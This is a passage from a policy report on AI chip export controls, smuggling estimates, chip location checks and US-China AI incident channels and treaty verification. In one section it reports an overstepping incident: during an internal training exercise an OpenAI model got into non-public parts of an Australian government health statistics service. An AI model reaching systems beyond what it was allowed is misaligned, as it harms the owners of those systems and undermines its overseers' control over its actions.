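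How much protection a partner gets from this depends on what it sells. If the Netherlands withheld ASML's machines, the harm would take a long time to appear, whereas factories use up memory chips and photoresists every day. If South Korea halted memory shipments, American companies would be unable to finish new AI processors once stocks ran out. South Korea and Japan therefore have more immediate leverage than the Netherlands, while Greece or Costa Rica has almost none. A halt would also be expensive for South Korea, since SK Hynix and Samsung would immediately lose some of their best customers. That expense makes a Korean threat less credible, but it also gives South Korea and the United States a reason to settle a quarrel early.

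Dealings between the United States and China suggest that such restraint can work even without trust. In 2025 each could cut off something the other needed, and both stepped back. But mutual dependence restrains a government only when it considers what its partners might do in return. In June 2026 American officials were trying to contain a jailbreak within hours, and there is no sign that they weighed the effect on Japanese or British hospitals, or feared a response from either country's government. Partners could reduce this risk by agreeing to warn each other before they interrupt a supply or a service, and by naming the officials who must answer the call. Such an agreement would take little time or effort to arrange, and partners could easily see whether a government had kept it.

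## Joint export controls and enforcement against chip smuggling

Governments that promise to supply each other also have to agree on which buyers to refuse. An export control seldom works if only one supplier country applies it. Suppose a Chinese chip factory buys 60 etching machines a year from American companies and 40 from a Japanese one. If the US government blocks the American sales and the Japanese company doubles its output, the factory is short of 20 machines instead of 60. The American companies lose income that would have paid for research, and a competitor gains it. Each supplier country would therefore prefer that the others block most of the sales.

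The United States can persuade other suppliers to adopt the same controls, or it can apply its own law to their goods. Under its foreign direct product rule, a company in Taiwan or Japan may need an American licence for a product it made at home with certain American software or equipment. The rule lets Washington restrict sales of most advanced chips, because nearly all chip factories use some American machines. It also annoys allies and gives their companies a reason to stop using American parts.

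### From CoCom to the 2023 agreement

During the Cold War, Western governments coordinated through CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, which began work in Paris in 1950. Its members, eventually 17, kept common lists of goods to withhold from the Soviet bloc. A member that wanted an exception needed the consent of all the others. But CoCom had no treaty and no inspectors, so each government policed its own exporters.

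In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, supplied the Soviet Union with computer-controlled milling machines that could shape quieter submarine propellers. Toshiba Machine had told Japanese officials that it was exporting a simpler model, so they approved the export and CoCom's veto did not stop it. An employee of the trading company involved reported the sale to CoCom in 1985, but the Japanese officials at first accepted Toshiba Machine's denial. After the sale became public in 1987, members of the US Congress smashed a Toshiba radio outside the Capitol. Analysts still disagree about how much the machines mattered, since Soviet submarines had begun to get quieter before the machines arrived.

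CoCom closed in 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, has 42 members and much weaker rules. Members agree on control lists by consensus, but each decides which exports to license. One member may sell what another has refused to sell, as long as it reports certain sensitive sales afterwards. Russia is a member, so it can block additions to the lists. China and Taiwan are not members.

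The United States therefore turned to a smaller group when it restricted sales of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022. It reached an understanding with Japan and the Netherlands in January 2023, but the three governments published no text. Japan began requiring export licences for 23 types of equipment that July. In September the Netherlands began requiring them for ASML's more advanced deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which are older technology than extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines but can still print fairly advanced chips. The Netherlands had allowed no EUV sales to China since 2019.

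Chinese factories bought chipmaking machines in the months between the announcement of the controls and the deadline. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 24% in the second quarter of 2023 to 46% in the third, partly because ASML was clearing old orders. Three governments can agree more easily than 42 can reach consensus, but a delay before controls take effect can still remove much of their benefit.

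In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that issues export licences, extended its export controls to more foreign-made equipment. *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* exempted Japan, the Netherlands and other countries that the United States trusted to run their own controls, which freed their companies from some American licensing requirements.

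### The rules in December 2026

American policy on chip exports has changed direction several times. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, would have set up a worldwide licensing system for AI chips that sorted countries into tiers, and added controls on the weights of some closed models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. BIS formally repealed most of it, including the listing for model weights, on 19 November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

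Chip sales to China became easier in the meantime. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip there, with a quarter of the revenue going to the US government. The following month, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for chips up to about the H200's level. The rule caps total shipments of a product to China at half of what the seller has shipped to US customers, and it requires the buyer to screen its own customers for unauthorised remote users. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the policy could permit exports of up to one million chips.

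The rule of 19 November 2026 tightened controls on foreign data centres, where Chinese companies could legally rent restricted chips. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. BIS measures computing in "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so it scores about 15,800. The threshold for "significant" computing is 12 million. That equals roughly 760 H100s, or about 1% of the estimated capacity of Huawei's site at Horinger.

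The rule regulates the chips, which are clearly exports, according to how their owner will use them. It does not declare that renting a computer is an export, so it avoids the legal question that the June order on Anthropic's models raised.

| Item | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Chips up to the H200's level, sold to China | Case-by-case review, with a volume cap and other conditions |
| Faster chips, such as Nvidia's Blackwell series, sold to China | BIS presumes that it will refuse |
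| AI chips for Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand | Licence needed since 19 November, except for most buyers with US headquarters |
| AI chips for data centres serving Chinese companies | Licence needed above the 12 million threshold |
| High-bandwidth memory | Licence needed to sell it to China as a separate part |
| Chipmaking machines | The United States, Japan and the Netherlands each license advanced machines; no EUV sales to China |
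| Model weights | No listing since the repeal of the AI Diffusion Rule |

These rules are not fully consistent. The Council on Foreign Relations points out that the H200 contains a type of memory that American companies may not sell separately to China.

Congress may soon narrow the president's choices on chip exports. On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the annual defence bill. The text includes three bills on exports of chips and chipmaking machines, and was on track to pass within days, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), a summary of Bloomberg's reporting. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) explains that the AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The Match Act is meant to align allies'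 controls on chipmaking machines with American ones.

### A licence decision, step by step

Take an invented Malaysian cloud company, Selat, that orders 1,000 H200s from an American server maker.

1. **Item.** The server maker works out whether the chip is on the control list. An H200 scores the same 15,800 as an H100, far above the 4,800 at which controls on AI chips begin.
2. **Destination.** Malaysia was not on the list of destinations that needed a licence for these chips until 19 November 2026. Now it is.
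3. **End user.** BIS looks past Selat to its owners. If its ultimate parent were American, the server maker could normally ship the chips and report the sale. If the parent were Chinese, Selat would need a licence wherever its building stood. That requirement dates from November 2023, but BIS still found it necessary to publish BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) to make the point clear.
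4. **End use.** Selat plans to rent out the chips. If Chinese companies took 700 of them, their total would be about 11.1 million, below the threshold. With 800 it would be 12.7 million. BIS adds up data centres that work as a linked whole, and a later change of customers can trigger the requirement again.
5. **Intelligence.** The Commerce, Defense, State and Energy departments can all review an application. Inside BIS, an analysis office draws on public, intelligence and other government sources and also runs end-use checks, according to the Future of Life Institute.

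Partner governments matter most at the last step. Singapore's company records might show that Selat's director also runs a business under investigation, and Malaysian customs might know that Selat's previous servers left the country within a week. Neither fact appears on the application. If a partner supplies such a fact in confidence, originator control applies, and BIS may have to refuse Selat without telling it why, which leaves an honest company unable to correct a mistake. BIS could reduce this problem by asking the partner, before deciding, for a summary it can share with Selat.

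Officials can also approve a sale with conditions, such as a ban on moving the chips or a right to inspect them. How well these conditions work depends on how well someone can later check that the buyer is following them.

### How many chips have been diverted

Diversion is the movement of controlled goods to a buyer or use that the licence does not allow. The most thorough public estimate, from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is about a third of all AI computing capacity in China.

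Epoch AI estimated the scale of chip smuggling to China in two ways. On the export side, it added up indictments and press investigations, which allege the diversion of nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It then adjusted for false or exaggerated allegations and for undetected cases. The adjustment for undetected cases affects the result most. Assuming half of the alleged chips reached China, the total would be 1.5 million if investigators had found 10% of all smuggling, 600,000 if they had found 25%, and under 190,000 if they had found 80%. Epoch AI considers detection rates anywhere from 10% to 80% plausible.

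The other estimate is based on the number of dealers in the Chinese market and how much each sells. Its median is 700,000, compared with 530,000 for the export-side estimate. The agreement is reassuring, but the two estimates are not fully independent because some of the same cases appear in both.

Other researchers have found comparable quantities. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. It called the data patchy and probably unreliable. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), the research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. That would be roughly a million H100s, assuming about 1.4 kilowatts for each chip and its share of the cooling.

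Governments can also check for smuggling by comparing their trade records, which can reveal gaps that neither country's records show alone. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI. Differences in how customs offices record goods in transit could explain part of this gap.

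### Prosecutors, inspectors and transit countries

Enforcement is difficult mainly because no one has all the facts. Nvidia knows which chips it made, a server company knows who paid, customs officers know what an exporter declared, and the data centre's owner knows what hardware is installed there.

The largest prosecution so far involves employees of the American server maker Supermicro. US prosecutors accuse them of sending servers worth $2.5 billion to a company that passed many of them on to China. According to the indictment, $510 million worth of them reached China in April and May 2025. BIS had held up shipments to that company long before the charges became public, so a government may know about a diversion well before its partners can read about it.

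Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia had catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The gap of about 50,000 doesn't prove smuggling on its own, since it may have an innocent explanation. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found that Megaspeed's owners may have ties to China. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that House Democrats want records showing whether US officials mishandled the inquiry into Megaspeed.

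C4ADS also traced 50 shipments, worth $13.4 million, through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. That is far less than Epoch AI's total, but C4ADS counted only chips named in public documents.

The head of BIS's enforcement arm described it to Congress as "small compared to our mission", in testimony published by the Commerce Department (2026). BIS requested $450 million for 2027, up from $235 million, according to Mondaq. The money would pay for 290 more enforcement agents and 40 export control officers abroad. Megaspeed alone spent $4.6 billion on Nvidia hardware, about ten times the requested budget.

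Officers abroad need the consent of the host country, whose law may not cover the offence. Singapore, for example, does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls. In February 2025 it charged three men with fraud over servers that went on to Malaysia, alleging that they had lied to the suppliers about who would use the equipment. Malaysia's trade minister said in an interview reported by Fortune (2025) that the United States had asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips. In July 2025 Malaysia began requiring a permit and 30 days' notice before anyone re-exports American AI chips.

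The new American licence requirement still applies to both countries. BIS filed it on 16 November, one day after Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration on secure supply chains. A government that had tightened its own checks could fairly ask what it had gained by doing so. The United States could address this by exempting countries that share re-export records and admit inspectors, much as it exempted Japan and the Netherlands from its equipment rules.

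### Location checks on chips

Governments would depend less on paperwork if they could check a chip's location remotely. One method is to time the chip's reply to a trusted server. The server sends a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key stored in its hardware and returns. Light travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so each millisecond of the round trip allows at most 100 kilometres of distance. If a server in Singapore gets the reply in five milliseconds, the chip is within about 500 kilometres. It cannot be in Shanghai, some 3,800 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take at least 38 milliseconds.

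Network delays can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but never nearer. The method therefore works well for showing a chip is still in Kuala Lumpur, but poorly for locations near the Chinese border. It also fails if someone can copy the key. A chip that stops responding may have been stolen, but it may also be broken, switched off, or on a network its owner has cut off from the internet for security.

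The Chip Security Act, one of the bills in the defence package, would make some form of checking compulsory. Under the version a House committee passed in March 2026, the Commerce Department would have up to a year to require a security mechanism for exported chips. The mechanism could be a signal like the one above or an on-site audit. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill calls for "periodic" audits rather than surprise ones, so a dishonest owner could prepare for them. Rehman has no legal training, but the objection is sound, and nuclear inspectors use short-notice visits for the same reason.

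The industry has given conflicting public and private accounts of whether chip tracking is practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, said Nvidia representatives had told him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not comment.

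A former BIS agent quoted by Export Compliance Daily (2025) expected that officials would have to investigate many false alarms. The concern is reasonable, because if a region had 500,000 chips and one in 1,000 wrongly failed a monthly check, investigators would get 500 false alarms a month. They could manage this by following up only when many chips at one site fail together, since large diversions matter most.

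Privacy and trust are harder to settle. A register of chip locations could help competitors and saboteurs, because it would show where a company or a foreign ministry keeps its computers and how many it has. Buyers may also suspect that a chip that can report its location can be made to do other things remotely. In July 2025, after American lawmakers had proposed tracking chips, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible "backdoors" in the H20, an earlier chip for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that its chips had any. A location check does not need a remote off switch, and suppliers could let customers' governments inspect the code to confirm that there is none. An ally might accept location checks more readily if a neutral body held the records and told the US government only about failed checks.

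### China's draft controls on AI technology

China is also building its own export controls. On 16 October 2026 its commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's export control catalogue. The July 2025 version, translated in CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), had already added methods for making lithium-ion batteries, an industry China leads.

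The draft would ban exports of 14 of the new technologies and require permission to export the other 26. According to the Chinese state media report *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (Global Times, 2026), the ban would cover the core technology of large models trained on China's key sensitive data, as well as AI agents that serve defence, core government work or critical information systems. The draft also lists design methods for AI chips with stacked components.

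Under the Chinese draft, companies would need permission to deploy models containing restricted technology abroad, but foreigners could still use Chinese models over the internet. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that technology already public through papers or open-source releases would be exempt. Washington has mostly restricted hardware, in which the US and its allies lead. Beijing already restricts minerals and would now restrict know-how too. The American order of June went further than the Chinese draft in one respect, by stopping foreigners from using a model at all.

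The official reason is to protect national security and prevent misuse, which resembles the American one. Foreign institutes can continue testing Chinese open-weight models if the final list keeps its exemptions. But if officials later treat new releases as restricted exports, other governments would lose one of their best sources of evidence about Chinese progress.

### Effects on Chinese AI and on allied companies

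The strongest evidence that the controls work is the shortage of chips in China. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. That is under 4% of Nvidia's output, which will be equivalent to 23 million H100s, and it would be only 6% even at the extremes of the estimate. Without EUV machines, China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, can fit only about half as many transistors as TSMC into the same area. Much of Huawei's recent production has depended on foreign parts that it stockpiled or smuggled. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, never money.

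Smuggling has not closed the gap. If 660,000 H100-equivalents were a third of China's total at the end of 2025, China had about two million, which is less than a tenth of what Nvidia will make in 2026.

Critics of the controls also have evidence. Huawei's output nearly doubled in a year, from 800,000 chips in 2025. Futurum's *Escape Velocity* puts China only one generation behind in high-bandwidth memory and reports that the Chinese memory maker YMTC's quarterly sales grew fivefold between early 2023 and late 2025. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* notes that Chinese chips now run strong open-weight models and that developers have trained some models on these chips. It argues that scarcity pushed Chinese developers towards efficient methods, which they then published. According to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*,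 Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, has said that he leads a network of more than 2,000 companies aiming for over 70% self-sufficiency in chips by 2028.

The growth is real, but the controls may not have caused it. China had made self-sufficiency in chips a national goal years before 2022. When Washington allowed H20 sales again in July 2025, Beijing restricted the imports itself, so Nvidia did not simply regain its customers. The available evidence suggests that the controls have greatly reduced the computing power in China and probably sped up work on substitutes, which are not yet good or plentiful enough to make up the difference. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its foreign stockpile in 2026, so 2027 will be a better test.

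Chinese open-weight models trail closed ones by only months on cyber tasks, even though China has less computing power. The controls look more effective at limiting how many models and agents China can run than at preventing it from gaining a given capability.

Licensing policy may now matter more than smuggling. IFP estimates that the January rule could allow the export of up to one million H200s. These would provide more computing power than Huawei's entire output in 2026, and more than the central estimate for all chips smuggled by the end of 2025.

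Allied companies bear part of the cost of export controls. China brought in about 44% of sales at Tokyo Electron, Japan's largest maker of chip equipment, in the year to March 2024. At the end of 2025, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier (2026), BIS removed three facilities in China from a programme that let them receive American equipment without individual licences. All three belonged to South Korean memory makers. Slow licensing adds uncertainty. Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* reports that officials suspended all licence processing for months in early 2025. According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers have delayed or cancelled since the November rule.

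Equipment makers' early results were better than they had feared, because Chinese factories stocked up and kept buying older machines that the rules allowed. Each time the rules widen, these sales protect the companies less. The Netherlands and Japan would find further limits easier to defend at home if the United States were giving up comparable sales. As long as Washington takes a share of the revenue from H200 chips sold to China, the Dutch government will struggle to justify asking ASML to refuse the same customers.

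## What the United States and China could tell each other

The United States and China restrict each other's access to chips, minerals and know-how, but some dangers from AI threaten both. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached patients' records. If the service had belonged to a Chinese ministry, officials in Beijing might have mistaken the intrusion for an American attack.

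### What rivals can exchange safely

The best facts for rivals to exchange are those that help the recipient protect itself without helping it build a better model or weapon. The table ranks five candidates from easiest to hardest to justify.

| Information | What a message could contain | What it should leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency contacts | Names, telephone numbers, hours, languages | Nothing sensitive is involved |
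| Notice of a serious incident | When it began, which systems it affects, whether it continues | The model's identity, test scores and methods of attack |
| Warning of criminal or terrorist misuse | The planned act, the likely target, signs to look for | How the sender found out |
| Safety test methods | Grading rules, number of attempts, common errors | Hacking and weapons tasks, ways to get the most out of a model |
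| Facts about large training projects | Size and timing, in broad ranges | Algorithms, data, exact dates |

Sharing a contact list reveals almost nothing, but the list helps only if someone answers. The American and Chinese defence ministries agreed in 2008 to set up a direct telephone link, but in February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary.

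An incident notice can stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack. But it also reveals that someone has a model capable of causing the incident, which may make a rival speed up. A confidential channel like the one in Ding's model can't prevent this when the rival receives the notice, so the notice should describe the damage and how to stop it, not the model's abilities.

The United States and China can build on existing police cooperation to warn each other about AI misuse. In November, Xi Jinping said that cooperation with the United States on drugs and online fraud had produced good results, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). But the two governments disagree about who is a terrorist. In 2020, Washington removed a Uyghur group from one of its terrorist lists, though Beijing blames the group for attacks in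 Xinjiang. An agreement that listed acts rather than groups, such as attacking a hospital or making a pathogen, would avoid most of this dispute.

Sharing safety methods with an enemy has a precedent. In the early 1960s American officials publicly described the general idea of coded locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, partly because they hoped the Soviet Union would adopt them. A rogue Soviet officer with a warhead would have threatened Americans too. AI test methods are harder to separate from the technology itself, because a prompt that reveals a model's full hacking ability also helps an attacker use that ability.

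Facts about training projects come last because news of a close race can make both sides less careful, and because a government could gain a secret lead by lying. These facts are worth exchanging mainly when both governments can check what the other says and either have agreed to a limit or want to explain a build-up.

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round that year.

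In Lima that November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement put a shared principle on record without requiring either side to give up much. It did not rule out AI in systems that detect a missile launch or advise a commander, and it gave neither government a way to inspect the other's software.

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed at their Beijing summit in May 2026 to start a new dialogue on AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Diplomats and science officials shaped the earlier talks, but Fudan University notes that trade negotiators now coordinate them because they already meet often. China's commerce ministry confirmed that the first session took place in September during trade consultations in the United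 States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that Washington had proposed to China a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. Bessent wanted the two leading AI countries to be more open with each other, Sedensky (2026) reports in *Bessent*. The proposal left out export controls on chips, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*.

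Trump and Xi accepted the idea at the White House that week. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two governments' nearly identical accounts. The governments announced a dialogue on risks and benefits and a communication channel for incidents. The American text uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", where the Chinese text has "AI". The difference could cause trouble if one side later argued that an accident with an ordinary model did not count. The two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

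The two governments have taken longer to design the channel than to agree to have one. On 3 October, a week after the summit, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) still described the system as something the United States was going to propose. In mid-November, EconoTimes found no public statement about who would staff the channel, which incidents would count or what should happen after an alert. It cited a warning by the writer Christopher LaRoche that, without shared criteria, one government could mistake a technical fault for an attack.

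Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the two countries to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary of the dialogue did not mention testing. When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for more coordination on AI safety and for AI to stay under human control. China's account of the meeting includes no new agreement on AI. At the Asia-Pacific summit there, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

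| Exchange | What the governments agreed | What had publicly operated by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva talks, 2024 | To discuss AI risks | One meeting |
| Nuclear statement, 2024 | Human control over the use of nuclear weapons | No means of checking |
| AI dialogue, 2026 | Talks on risks and benefits, with a round in November | One session in September; no public report of the November round |
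| Incident channel, 2026 | A direct way to send alerts | No reported alert |
| Exchange of test methods | Nothing published; the United States expects it | No reported exchange |

*Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) calls for regular contact between the two governments. Officials could practise with little effort by exchanging monthly test messages and rehearsing their response to an invented incident. This would show whether the right person answers the telephone and has the authority to reply.

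### Routes through the United Nations

The United Nations offers both countries a way to talk that depends less on relations between their presidents. The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, brought together all 193 member states. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that the United States took part only at working level. The next session will be in New York in May 2027, and the Dialogue currently has no mandate to meet after that.

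A scientific panel with 40 members from all UN regions presented its first report in Geneva. According to the report, the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has about 15%. The panel's leaders, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, chose not to recommend policies, to avoid politicising the evidence. This should make it easier for Washington and Beijing to accept the same facts. Neither government will give secrets to a panel that publishes its findings, but the panel could propose a definition of a serious AI incident. The two governments have yet to publish one.

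There may be little time for this at UN meetings. In consultations before the Dialogue, governments ranked building countries' AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. Technical cooperation can also happen outside the formal sessions. At another Geneva meeting that week, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, invited organisations worldwide to pool methods for testing models. American researchers could contribute public tests without a treaty.

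### How to check a declaration

Alerts need little verification because the recipient can compare them with its own computer records, but claims about training projects need much more. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers how the United States and China could check each other's compliance with a bilateral deal. It assumes that a government might spend billions of dollars to deceive the other side.

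Suppose both countries promised to declare every data centre with more than 10,000 advanced AI chips. They could check each declaration in four steps:

1. **Declare.** China lists a site with 50,000 chips, their serial numbers and the company that runs them.
2. **Compare with outside evidence.** American analysts study satellite images, sales records and the electricity supply. At 1.4 kilowatts a chip, including cooling, the site should draw 70 megawatts. Its cooling equipment suggests 112.
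3. **Inspect.** Inspectors pick chips at random and look for their serial numbers on the list. If the extra 42 megawatts served 30,000 undeclared chips, a random sample of ten would include at least one of them about 99% of the time.
4. **Investigate discrepancies.** If the inspectors find undeclared chips, China has to explain them by a deadline. If they find none, the cooling system may simply be oversized.

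In North Korea, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) found strong evidence of a false declaration but could not make the country correct it. In 1992 North Korea told the IAEA that it had separated a small amount of plutonium on one occasion, but the agency's samples indicated that it had done so several times. When the IAEA asked to inspect two suspected waste sites, North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

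Inspectors could also spot undeclared chips in a declared building much more easily than they could find an undeclared building. Smuggling has already left many chips in China out of official records. If China had about two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and a register missed 10% of them, the 200,000 unregistered chips could carry out a training run the size of Grok 4's in under three months.

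### What each method would reveal

No single method could check an agreement reliably. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes six layers of verification, including security features inside chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and people such as whistleblowers. If each layer had a 40% chance of catching a violation and they failed independently, the six together would catch it about 95% of the time. In practice, a state that controls its engineers, buildings and chips might defeat several layers at once.

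| Method | What it checks | Maturity | What a spy could learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Who holds each chip, and where | Could start now for new chips; would miss many old ones | The size and location of each cluster |
| Power monitoring | Whether a site's electricity use fits its declaration | Meters exist; telling training from other heavy use is less reliable | When a large training run starts and ends |
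| Devices on network cables | Whether chips are working together on one large run | Early research | Traffic patterns, or even the weights if the device is insecure |
| Security features in chips | What a chip has run | Some features exist; they have no proven record against a hostile state | The activity of each chip |
| Sealed training records | Whether a declared run matches its description | Small experiments | Little while sealed; data, code and weights if handled carelessly |
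| Inspectors and whistleblowers | What people can see or already know | Long used in arms control, but untested for AI agreements | Building layouts, security arrangements, unrelated secrets |

Power monitoring gives away less than most other methods, but it can't distinguish a dangerous model from a harmless one. Sealed records could reveal much more about a training run. Yonadav Shavit described such a scheme in a 2023 paper, *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* At regular intervals, the developer calculates a hash, or short digital fingerprint, of the model weights and deposits it with the inspectors. Nobody can work out the weights from the hash, but any later change to the weights would produce a different hash.

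To check the record, inspectors choose a few stretches of the training run. The developer supplies the starting weights and data for each, and a computer that both sides trust repeats the calculation. Chips can round numbers slightly differently each time, so the results will not match exactly, and the two sides have to agree beforehand on how large a difference to accept.

Greater certainty requires more compute. Suppose a training run has 1,000 equal stretches and the developer has falsified 20. Repeating ten at random would catch at least one of the 20 only 18% of the time. Repeating 100 would raise the chance to 88%, but would take a tenth of the compute of the original run. Even if every repeated stretch matched the developer's records, that would not rule out a second run on chips that the state never declared.

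The two governments would have to build the trusted computer together, which may be the hardest part. Each would worry that the other had hidden a way to copy the weights or fake a result. They could buy ordinary parts, choose some at random to take apart, keep the computer off every network and destroy its memory afterwards. They could develop and test these methods on an old open-weight model before either had to trust the computer with a secret.

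### Hotlines, inspectors and accident reports

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, Washington took almost 12 hours to receive and decode one of Nikita Khrushchev's messages. The two governments agreed on a direct teletype link the following June. The link worked partly because each leader controlled the weapons they were discussing. With AI, a company may know about an incident days before its government does, and the victim may not know whose model is responsible, which was true of Hugging Face at first. An AI hotline therefore also needs a fast way for companies to alert their own government, and no general US federal law requires them to do so.

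Nuclear inspections had advantages that AI inspections would lack. Under a 1987 treaty, American inspectors watched the gates of a missile factory at Votkinsk and Soviet inspectors watched a plant in Utah. Missiles are large and can't be copied over a network. Chips are also physical objects, but an owner can switch them from medical research to weapons design without moving anything. A trained model's weights fit on a few storage drives. Inspections could therefore help enforce a limit on large training runs much better than a ban on possessing a particular model.

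Arms control also took time. Soviet leaders resisted intrusive inspections for decades before they accepted them in the 1987 treaty, whereas AI developers release new models every few months. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that shocks such as the Cuban crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001 led to fairly quick cooperation, even between rivals. A crisis may create the will for an agreement, but monitoring devices take time to develop, which is a good reason to build and test them before anyone has agreed to use them.

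Aviation offers a model for learning from failures. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA rather than to the regulator, which could suspend their licences. Internationally, the country where a plane crashes leads the investigation, and the country that designed or built the plane may take part. After a China Eastern Airlines Boeing jet crashed in China in 2022, American experts helped recover data from the flight recorders. Three years later, China still had not published a full explanation, even though aviation has established rules and involves little military secrecy.

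AI incidents are usually harder to investigate than air crashes, which leave wreckage, because the evidence may exist only in the developer's logs. Airlines worldwide also fly the same aircraft, so each has an interest in reading a rival's accident report, whereas a report on a frontier model may help a competitor more than a user. The aviation approach fits best when an incident involves an open-weight model that both countries use, because neither government would have to reveal a secret to explain what went wrong.

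### Deception, delay and self-interest

Sceptics have good reason to doubt that either government will be honest. In 2015 Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised that neither government would hack to steal trade secrets for commercial gain, and they set up a hotline on cybercrime. Security companies saw fewer Chinese break-ins around that time, but by 2018 a senior NSA official was accusing China of breaking the promise. On an AI channel, a government could pass off a deliberate attack as an accident, or send a false alert and watch how the other side's defenders respond.

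Each side also suspects the other of stalling. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) judged that Beijing aimed to use the May summit to buy time and forestall new tariffs and export controls. Chinese state media and commentators claimed that Washington wanted AI talks because it feared losing its lead, according to Asia Times (2026). The Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) expects future meetings to manage tensions without resolving the main conflicts.

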